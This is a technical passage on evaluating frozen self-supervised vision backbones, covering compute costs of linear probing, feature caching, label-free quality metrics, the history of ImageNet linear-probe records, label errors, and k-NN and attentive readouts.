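- **Linear probing for 90 epochs, with new random crops each time:** about 2 × 10¹⁸.
- **Fine-tuning for 100 epochs:** about 6.8 × 10¹⁸, if a training step costs three forward passes.

Fine-tuning requires more computation per step because it backpropagates gradients through the whole backbone, which takes roughly twice as much work as the forward pass, while linear probing computes gradients only for the classifier. The classifier uses 768,000 multiply-adds to score an image and about as many to compute the gradient for its weights, which together is less than a ten-thousandth of the backbone's work.

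### Saving the features

A frozen backbone always gives the same features for the same image, so an evaluator who doesn't need new crops each epoch can run it once per image, save the features and train the classifier on them. Ninety epochs of classifier training then take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds, or 0.8% of one backbone pass over the training set. The 50,000 validation images add another 4%, so the whole evaluation takes about 1.05 passes instead of 90.

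The features take up little space. At four bytes per number, the ViT-Base's 1.28 million vectors of 768 numbers need 3.9 GB, and a ResNet-50's longer vectors need 10.5 GB. A readout that uses the patches separately needs all 196 of the ViT-Base's patch tokens for each image, which would take about 770 GB to save.

At larger scales, recomputing features can be better than storing them. In *CanViT*, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) saved patch features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, as training targets for another network. The features of 13.2 million images filled 19 TiB, or about 1.6 MB per image, compared with 3 KB for a single ViT-Base vector. They estimate that recomputing the features during training would have needed no storage but raised total training compute by about 41%.

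Caching prevents fresh augmentation, since the classifier gets the same vector for an image in every epoch. Evaluators can partly restore the variety by saving vectors for several random crops of each image. Ten crops would require ten backbone passes over the dataset and 39 GB of storage. The evaluator also has to decide in advance which layers and tokens to save, and changing the image resolution later means running the backbone again.

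It's unclear how much accuracy a linear probe loses when it is trained without augmentation. Balestriero and colleagues reproduce an experiment on a SimCLR ResNet-50 in which probes trained after pretraining got no augmentation. The linear probe never overfitted, whereas a probe with several layers peaked after a few epochs and then got worse. This suggests that a linear probe can be trained for a long time on fixed features without overfitting, but augmentation might still have raised its accuracy.

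Saved features also make it possible to skip gradient descent. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, needed probes for 260 models on ten datasets, and computed each one directly by penalised least squares:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of X holds one image's features, scaled to length one. The matching row of Y has a 1 in the column for that image's class and zeros elsewhere, and λ is 0.001. For ViT-Base features on ImageNet, the largest part of this calculation, XᵀX, takes under 10¹² multiply-adds, or about one thirty-thousandth of the computation needed to run the training set through the backbone once. The method has no learning rate to tune, but it minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy, so its scores aren't interchangeable with those of the standard recipe.

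### Training many classifiers at once

Evaluators who want fresh augmentation can also share the backbone's computation among many classifiers. The program runs each batch through the backbone once and passes the features to every classifier, each with its own learning rate or choice of features. It then adds up their losses and updates them together. No classifier's weights affect another's loss, so each ends up the same as if it had been trained alone on the same batches.

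Training a hundred classifiers on the same ViT-Base features adds less than 1% to the compute for the forward passes, while a hundred separate runs would take a hundred times the compute of one. The classifiers have about 77 million weights in total, which take up roughly 0.3 GB of memory, not counting the optimiser's state. Balestriero and colleagues describe using this method to compare learning rates and numbers of features, and to compare the CLS token with averaged patches. Kabra and colleagues' search over five learning rates could also use a single stream of features.

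Once the backbone's features are saved, retraining the linear classifier from different random starts takes very little extra compute. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* extracts features without random augmentation, so the five probes it trains on each backbone can share one set. Changing a setting that affects the backbone's input, such as cropping or resolution, requires another pass through the backbone.

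### Estimated GPU time

Marks and colleagues estimated how long each protocol takes on ImageNet, using a machine with two NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics cards. The second column below gives the equivalent number of forward passes over the full training set, counting a fine-tuning step as three.

| Protocol | Equivalent passes | GPU-hours, ResNet-50 | GPU-hours, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
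| Linear probing, 100 epochs | 100 | 36 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning, 100 epochs | 300 | 94 | 184 |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of labels, 30 epochs | 9 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 1% of labels, 30 epochs | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

By these estimates, fine-tuning takes 2.6 times as long as linear probing, close to the predicted factor of three. The k-NN figure includes the backbone's computation but not the search for neighbours, so it is also roughly the GPU time needed to extract features for caching. On that basis, caching would cut the ViT's linear probe from 70 GPU-hours to between one and two.

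Without caching, linear probing takes about ten times as much GPU time as fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels. At these rates, testing all 26 of Marks and colleagues' models once would take about 22 GPU-hours with k-NN, 1,240 with linear probing and 3,250 with fine-tuning.

### Probes trained during pretraining

Developers often want to follow a model's accuracy during training. Lebailly and Tuytelaars pretrained each of their main models for seven days on eight NVIDIA A100 cards, which is 1,344 GPU-hours. Probing 20 checkpoints at 70 GPU-hours each would take 1,400 GPU-hours, slightly more than the pretraining, although on slower cards.

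An online probe avoids most of this computation by reusing features the backbone already computes for pretraining. At each step, the program passes these features to a linear classifier, compares its predictions with the labels and updates the classifier. The program stops the classifier's gradient from reaching the backbone, because otherwise the labels would help train the features and the pretraining would no longer be self-supervised.

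Balestriero and colleagues say that online probes take very little compute and give a good indication of later performance, but warn that they can mislead. The features keep changing while the classifier is being fitted to them. Suppose two classes differ along one direction in feature space and the backbone gradually rotates that direction by 90 degrees. The best possible linear accuracy stays the same, but a classifier that kept its old weights would fall to chance. An online probe keeps updating its weights, but it can lag behind the features. When the pretraining learning rate falls towards zero, the features settle and the probe catches up, so some of the late rise in its accuracy may not come from better features.

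The images can differ too. In joint-embedding methods, the online probe is trained on the heavily altered views used for pretraining. In MAE, the backbone processes only a quarter of each image's patches during training, so probing features of whole images would need an extra forward pass.

In the SimCLR experiment that Balestriero and colleagues reproduce, linear probes trained online (during pretraining) and linear probes trained afterwards performed about the same. This supports using online probes to monitor a SimCLR run, but the gap could be larger for methods whose features change faster or whose training images look less like the test images.

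### Estimating accuracy without labels

Linear probing needs labels even when it uses an online probe or cached features. ImageNet already has them, so a new evaluator doesn't have to label anything. Labelling a new collection of the same size at ten seconds per image would take about 3,600 hours, and much longer if each image needed a specialist.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, proposed choosing between training runs by the effective rank of their features. They collect the features of N images in a matrix Z with K columns and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the features extend in each direction. RankMe is then

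$$\text{RankMe}(Z) = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

Here H is the entropy of the singular values' shares of their total. Garrido and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability. Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2. Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 images, or 2% of ImageNet, are enough for an accurate estimate.

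A linear classifier can't create directions that the features lack, so features confined to a few directions limit how many classes it can separate. High rank is therefore necessary for good accuracy but not sufficient.

Balestriero and colleagues list five searches over settings, each within a single method (VICReg, SimCLR or DINO). Choosing the run with the highest RankMe gave an ImageNet accuracy 0.4 points below that of the best run on average, and 1.4 points below at worst. Choosing by α-ReQ, which measures how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, gave an accuracy 2.6 points below the best on average and 6.2 points below at worst.

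A more realistic test uses a dataset whose labels the developer doesn't have. Garrido and colleagues pretrained models on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and used RankMe to choose a VICReg setting without the iNaturalist labels. The setting chosen with RankMe scored 36.9% on iNaturalist, compared with 37.0% for the best setting and 35.6% for the one chosen by ImageNet accuracy. RankMe was less effective for SimCLR's temperature, where the value chosen with it scored 27.1% and the value chosen by ImageNet accuracy was the best, at 28.6%.

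RankMe is harder to use for comparing different methods. Garrido and colleagues compute it on the output of the projection head, which published models usually don't include. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore tested it on the backbone outputs of their 260 models, some supervised and some self-supervised. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the accuracy of their least-squares probes. Intrinsic dimension, explained below, should be low in a good model, so a strong negative correlation is a good result for that measure.

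| Measure | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RankMe divided by number of features | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.63 | −0.60 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

For roughly bell-shaped data, a correlation of 0.22 means that RankMe orders about 57% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that may partly reflect the number of features, since the correlation disappears on ImageNet once RankMe is divided by that number.

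Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the features locally. If μᵢ is the distance from image i to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest, the estimate for N images is N/Σ log μᵢ. An average log μᵢ of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20. A model can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high RankMe if its features lie on a thin, curved surface that winds through many directions.

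By the same calculation, intrinsic dimension would order about 72% of pairs correctly on ImageNet, but it's weak on Places-365 (scenes) and EuroSAT (satellite images). Arputharaj and colleagues caution that most of the models used ImageNet in training, and that how reliable each measure is depends on the architecture and training objective.

*LiDAR* (2023) tries to count only the directions that help with the pretraining task. It treats each image as its own class and the image's augmented views as the members of that class. If Σ_b is the covariance of the images' average features and Σ_w is the covariance of views around their image's average, it computes the effective rank of

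$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

from its eigenvalues. A feature that changes randomly from view to view can raise RankMe, but it contributes little here. In the paper's experiments, LiDAR correlated highly with later performance for every model, whereas RankMe correlated poorly for all but the worst-performing one. The drawback is that LiDAR needs several views of each image, and so more backbone passes per image.

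LeJEPA's training loss requires no extra computation. Balestriero and LeCun raise its rank correlation with linear probing accuracy from about 85% to nearly 99% by dividing the loss by λ^0.4, where λ is the weight on the Gaussian term. Changing λ changes the loss even if the features stay the same, so some correction makes sense. But they found the exponent by comparing losses with measured accuracies, and a developer without labels can't check whether it suits new data. A high correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the developer gives up by picking the run with the lowest loss. Garrido and colleagues measured this for RankMe.

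Saunshi and colleagues' shuffling argument implies that all of these estimates can stay the same while linear accuracy falls to chance. Swapping features between images only reorders the rows of Z, so RankMe and intrinsic dimension don't change. LiDAR and LeJEPA's loss don't change either, provided that all the views of an image move together and no two images share a view. The estimates are useful only because trained networks rarely arrange their features this badly, although Saunshi and colleagues' transformer came close in the experiment with pseudorandom pixels. A few labelled images per class would be enough to catch a failure that large, though not to rank two good models.

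## Linear probing as the standard benchmark for vision models

Linear probing remains the usual way to compare self-supervised vision models, and label-free estimates have not replaced it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) used DINOv2's version of the test to rate frozen backbones before connecting them to a language model. Over the roughly ten years that linear probing has been in use, the best self-supervised score on ImageNet has risen from about 30% to 88%.

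### Colourisation and the first frozen-layer tests

In *Colorful Image Colorization* (March 2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros trained a network to colour black-and-white photographs. The network receives the brightness of each pixel and predicts its colour, so any colour photograph already contains the correct answers. According to *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a network can colour an image correctly only if it recognises objects and groups the pixels that belong together.

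Zhang and colleagues tested whether their network had learned this by freezing it and training a separate linear classifier on each convolutional layer to predict ImageNet classes. They averaged neighbouring positions in the early layers to reduce the very large number of features to below 10,000. The first layer did worse than those of rival self-supervised networks, but from the second layer onwards the results were competitive, even though the network had no access to colour. Lack of colour lowered accuracy by about 6 points even for a network trained with labels.

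The scores were low by later standards. In the figures that later papers used for comparison, the colourisation network's best layer reached 31.5%, compared with 50.5% for the best layer of the same architecture (AlexNet) trained with labels.

Alain and Bengio released their paper on probes seven months later. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) credits them with introducing linear probes. The name does come from them, but Zhang and colleagues had already used the same procedure. Alain and Bengio wanted to understand what happens inside one network, and they pointed out that a probe can test for any property, not just the class. Theodoridis and colleagues use probes this way to check whether driving models encode the presence or orientation of a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, wanted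 to compare ways of training without labels, and the benchmark grew out of that use.

### Two benchmark studies in 2019

By 2019 there were many pretext tasks, but researchers tested them on different networks, layers and datasets. Two studies tried to make the comparisons consistent.

In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues proposed a benchmark of nine datasets and tasks. They argued that a good representation should work with few labels and little retraining, which favours simple classifiers on frozen features. ImageNet classification was only one part of what they recommended.

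*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) tested existing pretext tasks on different networks. Predicting image rotation, which had previously reached 38.7% accuracy with AlexNet, reached 55.4% with a wider, more modern network. This was a bigger improvement than most new pretext tasks had achieved. The ranking of the pretext tasks also depended on the architecture, so results from different networks were a poor basis for comparing methods.

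"Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning" found that in networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNets, the features did not get worse towards the final layers, unlike in AlexNet. This made it reasonable to probe only the final layer. Methods came to be compared by the accuracy of a single linear classifier trained on the final features of a ResNet-50.

### The contest on ResNet-50

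Contrastive methods then improved the score very quickly. The table gives the accuracy that each method's developers originally reported, in percent.

| Year | Method | Backbone | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CPC | ResNet-101 | 48.7 |
| 2019 | MoCo | ResNet-50 | 60.6 |
| 2019 | CPC v2 | ResNet-50 | 63.8 |
| 2020 | SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.3 |
| 2020 | MoCo v2 | ResNet-50 | 71.1 |
| 2020 | BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3 |
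| | Supervised training | ResNet-50 | 76.5 |

CPC (contrastive predictive coding) divides an image into overlapping patches and learns to pick out the features of a lower patch, given the patches above it. Like SimCLR, MoCo matches two views of an image, but it compares them with a stored queue of features from earlier batches, so it doesn't need a very large batch.

A shared benchmark made it easy to see which ideas helped. MoCo v2 added SimCLR's projection head and stronger augmentation to MoCo, which raised its linear-probe accuracy from 60.6% to 67.5% with the same 200 epochs of pretraining. Training for 800 epochs raised it to 71.1%.

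Part of the progress in the table came from longer training, since MoCo trained for 200 epochs and SimCLR and BYOL trained for 1,000. Larger networks also raised scores. SimCLR reached 76.5%, the accuracy of an ordinary supervised ResNet-50, but with a network four times as wide.

From 2021, competing methods moved to vision transformers, where masked image modelling did well after fine-tuning but often poorly in linear probing. *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists linear-probing accuracies of 15.7% for BEiT, an early masked method, and 71.0% for BYOL, both with a ViT-Small backbone.

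### The record up to 2026

The best scores depend heavily on the pretraining data, so it makes sense to separate models that used only ImageNet-1k from the rest.

Within the ImageNet-only group, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024), in *MIM-Refiner*, raised the accuracy of a ViT-Huge from 80.4% to 84.7%. They started from data2vec 2.0, a masked method that predicts features instead of pixels. They noticed that the middle blocks of masked models often have the best features for recognition, because the last blocks help with reconstruction, as they do in an MAE with a shallow decoder. They attached contrastive heads to several of the later blocks and continued training for a few epochs.

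*CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) modified the DINOv2 method, which trains one network to predict another's output for each hidden patch. CODI mixes 10% of the second network's output for the whole image into each of those targets, so that every patch also carries some information about the whole. With a ViT-Large, CODI reached 82.6%, compared with 81.6% for DINOv2's method retrained on the same data.

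Most of the figures below for larger collections come from *DINOv3*, in which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested many public models with the same recipe. Two others come from 2026 papers. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on billions of images and videos from Facebook and Instagram, first by masked reconstruction, then by predicting hashtags, and finally by matching images to captions. *MoE-ViE* (2026) presents an image-text model that activates only some of its parameters for each input.

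| Pretraining data | Model | Backbone | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k only | LeJEPA (2025) | ViT-H/14 | 79 |
| ImageNet-1k only | DINOv2 method, retrained (2026) | ViT-L/14 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-1k only | CODI (2026) | ViT-L/14 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-1k only | MIM-Refiner (2024) | ViT-H/14 | 84.7 |
| Larger, images only | Web-DINO (2025) | ViT-7B/14 | 85.9 |
| Larger, images only | DINOv2 (2023) | ViT-g/14 | 87.3 |
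| Larger, images only | DINOv3 (2025) | ViT-7B/16 | 88.4 |
| Larger, with text | MoE-ViE (2026) | H/14 | 88.9 |
| Larger, with text | SigLIP 2 (2025) | ViT-g/16 | 89.1 |
| Larger, with text | Perception Encoder (2025) | ViT-G/14 | 89.3 |
| Larger, with text and hashtags | Xray-Visual (2026) | 2-billion-parameter ViT | 89.3 |
| Larger, with class labels | ViT-22B (2023) | ViT-22B/14 | 89.5 |

The 2026 models have not clearly beaten the previous record. Xray-Visual ties with Perception Encoder, an image-text model from Meta, while processing 288 tokens per image instead of 1,024. ViT-22B, which Google trained on billions of labelled images, still scores slightly higher, but Siméoni and colleagues took its score from the original paper and warn that it was measured under a somewhat different protocol.

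LeJEPA's 79% is well below the best ImageNet-only result with the same architecture. Balestriero and LeCun present simplicity and stable training as LeJEPA's main attractions. It trains in a single stage, while MIM-Refiner needs two and its linear probing also searches over features from the last four blocks.

### Scores that move between papers

The gaps between the top models in the table are about as large as the differences between two tests of the same model. The largest DINOv2 scored 87.3% in Siméoni and colleagues' test, 87.0% in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) and 86.4% in *MoE-ViE*. That 0.9-point range equals the gap between DINOv3 and Perception Encoder.

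The ranking of models can also change between papers. Siméoni and colleagues put SigLIP 2 ahead of their own model, DINOv3, by 89.1% to 88.4%. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, which introduces a competing model that scored 86.3%, reports DINOv3 ahead of SigLIP 2 by 87.9% to 87.3%. Neither team had an obvious reason to favour its result. Image resolution might explain part of the disagreement. Siméoni and colleagues tested every self-supervised and image-text model on images large enough for 1,024 patches, and a model tested at a less suitable size could easily lose a percentage point.

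*MoE-ViE* reports 88.85% for its own model and 88.80% for Perception Encoder, a difference of only 25 images.

Older models can score far lower in a re-test than their developers reported. Dai and colleagues got 43.1% for MoCo v2, whose developers reported 71.1%. Their k-NN score for the same backbone was 61.8%, so the features clearly separated the classes better than the linear-probe score indicated. That score was probably low because the training recipe didn't suit MoCo v2, whose developers had used an unusually high learning rate. A record of developers' own scores is therefore likely to be fairer to older models than a single modern re-test, even though the developers used different recipes.

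### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A perfect model would not score 100%, because some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the validation labels are errors. Many other images show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor on a desk, but have only one label.

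Bad labels can change the ranking if some models lose more images to them than others. Ambiguous images can cause this even when the models recognise objects equally well. Suppose 5,000 validation images each contain two objects that would be correct answers. Two models always name one of the two, but the first picks the labelled one 59% of the time and the second picks it 50% of the time. The first model gets 450 more images right, which raises its overall accuracy by 0.9 points, the same size as the gap between Perception Encoder and DINOv3.

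A linear probe can learn to make such choices because the training and validation labels come from the same process. If annotators usually labelled desk scenes "monitor", a probe gains accuracy by predicting "monitor" for any desk scene, as long as the backbone's features help it identify the scene.

Researchers have built two alternative tests that help to detect these effects.

**ImageNet-ReaL** relabels the ImageNet validation images. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from several models and asked people which ones applied. They dropped about 3,000 images that had no suitable label. An image can have more than one correct label, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them.

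**ImageNet-V2** is a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. If years of tuning had fitted models to the particular images in the original validation set, their accuracy should be lower on V2.

### A near tie on the alternative tests

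Siméoni and colleagues trained each linear classifier on ImageNet-1k and tested it unchanged on the other test sets. The table gives some of their results, in percent. ObjectNet contains photos of everyday objects taken in deliberately difficult ways. Franca is a self-supervised model trained on open datasets.

| Model | Validation | V2 | ReaL | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 89.2 | 54.5 |
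| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 69.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 89.9 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 90.4 | 79.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 78.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 90.4 | 80.2 |
| ViT-22B (different protocol) | 89.5 | 83.2 | 90.9 | 74.3 |

DINOv3 trails Perception Encoder by 0.9 points on the validation set, by 0.2 on V2 and not at all on ReaL. The validation gap is too large to be sampling noise, which rarely exceeds about 0.25 points for two such models. V2 has 10,000 images, and if the models disagree on perhaps 10% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. So the V2 gap is indistinguishable from zero, and a true gap of 0.9 points would rarely shrink to 0.2 by chance.

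Perception Encoder is probably better at matching ImageNet's original labels and about equally good at naming something that is actually in the picture. Image-text training may not always have this effect. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) tested smaller versions of similar models and found that DINOv2, which was trained without text, did relatively better on the original labels. SigLIP 2 was half a point behind DINOv2 on the validation set, level with it on V2 and 0.9 points ahead on ReaL.

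ReaL, however, hardly separates good models. The gap between Franca and Perception Encoder is 4.5 points on the validation set but only 1.2 on ReaL. The best models all score between 90% and 91% on ReaL, though their accuracy should be close to 100% if wrong labels caused most of the remaining errors. Some of these errors must be real confusions between similar classes, and some are probably mistakes in the new labels. The probe's training labels also still have the original faults.

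V2 instead widens the gap between the same two models to 6.3 points. This agrees with what Recht and colleagues found for supervised classifiers. All the models they tested lost accuracy on the new images, but those that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, usually by a wider margin. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and found little sign that researchers had overfitted to the old test set.

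That matters for linear probing because evaluators often choose settings on the validation images. Siméoni and colleagues do this, and *Growing to See* (2026) chooses among seven learning rates this way. V2 isn't used for these choices, so it is a cleaner test, but its results have more sampling noise.

Developers don't always report all three scores. For the smaller DINOv3 models, Siméoni and colleagues reported only ReaL accuracy, so Berreby and colleagues trained their own probes to get ordinary validation scores. The ViT-Large scored 87.4%, a point below the DINOv3 flagship, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

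### ImageNet photographs in the pretraining data

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues described their ImageNet test as classification on "already seen data", because the colourisation network had trained on the same photographs. They used PASCAL VOC, a different dataset, to test whether the features also worked on new kinds of images. This distinction now gets less attention, but it applies to most models in the record table.

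The models pretrained only on ImageNet at least all have the same exposure to it. Exposure is harder to judge for models pretrained on larger collections, whose developers decide how closely the data should resemble ImageNet.

DINOv3 is the best-documented case. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and assembled the training data from three parts:

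1. They grouped the images into clusters by visual similarity and sampled evenly from the clusters. This gave 1.689 billion images that cover many kinds of content without too many copies of the most common ones.
2. They retrieved images that resemble those in selected existing datasets, so that the collection covers concepts relevant to later tasks.
3. They added public datasets directly, including ImageNet-1k and the larger ImageNet-22k.

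Each training step used either a batch drawn entirely from ImageNet-1k or a mixed batch from the rest of the training data. ImageNet-1k batches made up 10% of the total.

Ten percent of the images DINOv3 processed in its main training phase came from ImageNet-1k. The phase had a million steps with 4,096 images each, so this was about 410 million images, or roughly 320 passes over the dataset's 1.28 million photographs. CODI's ViT-Large, which trained only on ImageNet-1k, made 200 passes. DINOv3 processed each of its other images only about twice on average.

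The practice has spread to *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which reuses the DINOv3 dataset, again samples ImageNet-1k with 10% probability, and reports k-NN accuracy on ImageNet among its main results.

### The case for calling it an advantage

Siméoni and colleagues compared four versions of their data in shorter runs of 200,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Pretraining data | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, k-NN | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 |
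|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 87.0 |

Choosing images by retrieval, meaning by their similarity to existing datasets, gave a higher ImageNet score than clustering, by 1.3 points in linear probing and 4.6 in k-NN. On ObjectNet, which has many of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings, retrieval scored 1.6 points lower than clustering. We would expect this if part of the gain from retrieval is specific to photographs that look like ImageNet's.

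The comparison between DINOv2 and Web-DINO also suggests this. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained Web-DINO on the kind of web images that image-text models use, without selecting them for similarity to benchmark datasets. Web-DINO has about six times as many parameters as DINOv2 and beats it by 3.3 points on ObjectNet, but trails it by 1.4 on the ImageNet validation set. The models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the data alone, and DINOv2 also wins on some other difficult test sets.

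ImageNet's photographs also reflect human judgement, even after the labels are removed. People searched for images of each class, checked that the object was present, and kept roughly similar numbers for most classes. A model trained on these photographs benefits from that work and would not get the same help from 1.28 million random web images.

### The case against

Self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet does not expose the backbone to the class labels or, usually, the validation images. The ability to pretrain on unlabelled images from the target domain, such as medical scans or galaxy images, is also one of the main reasons to use self-supervised learning. Balestriero and LeCun pretrained LeJEPA on galaxy images, and it outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3 backbones trained on general photographs.

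Competing models are also linked to ImageNet. Mishra and colleagues rebalanced their captions using WordNet, the concept dictionary that ImageNet's classes come from. This raised a ViT-Base's linear probing accuracy on ImageNet from 65.4% to 72.7%. They also used ImageNet accuracy to evaluate a filter for poorly matched captions. ViT-22B was trained on billions of class labels, which are much closer to the ImageNet test than anything used to train DINOv3.

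DINOv3's results on other test sets also suggest that it did not simply specialise in ImageNet. It beats DINOv2 by 1.1 points on the ImageNet validation set and by 12.6 on ObjectNet, although both models saw ImageNet images in pretraining. Its accuracy drops by 7.0 points from the validation set to V2, compared with 7.7 for Perception Encoder. The V2 result is weaker evidence because V2 deliberately imitates the way ImageNet was put together, so familiarity with ImageNet's style of photograph would help on V2 as well.

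The exposure to ImageNet photographs seems to be a legitimate advantage. Its size is unknown because none of Siméoni and colleagues' four runs removes only the ImageNet-1k batches. Their full mixture scored 2.4 points higher than the raw pool. If half of that gain came from ImageNet photographs, it would be 1.2 points, more than the 0.9 points that separate DINOv3 from Perception Encoder.

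## Nearest-neighbour and attentive readouts of frozen features

k-NN classification and attentive probing also leave the backbone frozen, but their scores can be very different from a linear probe's. k-NN classification requires no training, while attentive probing trains a linear classifier and a small attention layer that weights the image patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports all three scores for the same networks. A ViT-Base pretrained with MAE scores 46.1% with k-NN, 67.7% with a linear probe and 75.6% with an attentive probe. For a ViT-Base pretrained with DINO, the scores are 76.1%, 77.3% and 77.8%, in the same order.

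### The weighted vote

Many k-NN evaluations follow the procedure in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018), which has four steps.

1. Run the labelled training images through the frozen backbone and scale each feature vector to length one.
2. Do the same for the test image, and compute its cosine similarity sᵢ with every training image i.
3. Keep the k training images with the highest similarity.
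4. Give each of these neighbours a vote for its own class, and predict the class with the largest total.

The total for class c is

$$w_c = \sum_{i \in N_k} \exp(s_i/\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

where N_k is the set of neighbours, yᵢ is the label of neighbour i, and the last factor is 1 if that label is c and 0 otherwise. The temperature τ controls how quickly votes shrink with distance. At the usual value of 0.07, a neighbour in almost the same direction as the test image counts roughly six times as much as one 30 degrees away, as *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) points out.

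Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a photograph are two beagles, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.78, and three foxhounds, with similarities of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66. A majority vote gives "foxhound". If the votes are instead weighted by similarity with a temperature of τ = 0.07, and the nearest beagle's vote counts as 1, the beagles get 1.75 votes and the foxhounds 0.56, so the prediction is "beagle". A very high temperature gives the same result as a majority vote, and a very low one gives the label of the nearest image.

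Searching for neighbours takes little compute. Comparing 50,000 validation images with 1.28 million training images, using 768 features per image, takes about 5 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, or 0.2% of the compute needed to run the training set through a ViT-Base once.

### Distances as they stand

Unlike the best linear probe, k-NN depends on the scale of the features, as the stretched version of the four-cluster example showed. If a feature with a wide spread encodes lighting, a photograph's nearest neighbours will be those with similar lighting, whatever they show. To score well with k-NN, a backbone has to place images of the same class close together without a trained layer to reweight its features, but the boundaries between classes don't have to be flat.

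*Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* suggests that k-NN may reflect the quality of a representation better than a trained classifier, because it relies directly on distances between features. The paper's method had an advantage under k-NN, since its training loss uses the same cosine similarities and temperature as the k-NN vote. On CIFAR-10, its features reached 80.8% with k-NN and 75.4% with a linear classifier. The split-brain autoencoder, an older method, predicts some of an image's colour channels from the others. On ImageNet, it reached 35.4% with a linear classifier on its best layer, but 11.8% with k-NN on a compressed version of its features.

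k-NN became a routine companion to linear probing after *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO. Its authors had found that linear probing and fine-tuning scores varied a lot with settings such as the learning rate. k-NN needed one pass over the data, no augmentation and only one choice, and k = 20 worked best in most of their runs. The table gives some of their ImageNet results, in percent.

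| Method | Backbone | Linear | k-NN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 60.7 | 8.4 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 64.8 | 9.6 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 75.3 | 67.5 | 7.8 |
| SwAV | ResNet-50, 5× width | 78.5 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| MoCo v2 | ViT-Small | 72.7 | 64.4 | 8.3 |
| DINO | ViT-Small | 77.0 | 74.5 | 2.5 |

Linear probing and k-NN often rank models in nearly the same order, as they did in Lee and colleagues' tests with normalised features, but there are large exceptions. SwAV's wide ResNet beats DINO's ViT-Small by 1.5 points in linear probing but trails it by 7.4 in k-NN. DINO's ViT-Small loses little accuracy when k-NN replaces the linear probe. This depends on both the method and the architecture, because DINO on a ResNet-50 and MoCo v2 on a ViT-Small each lose about 8 points.

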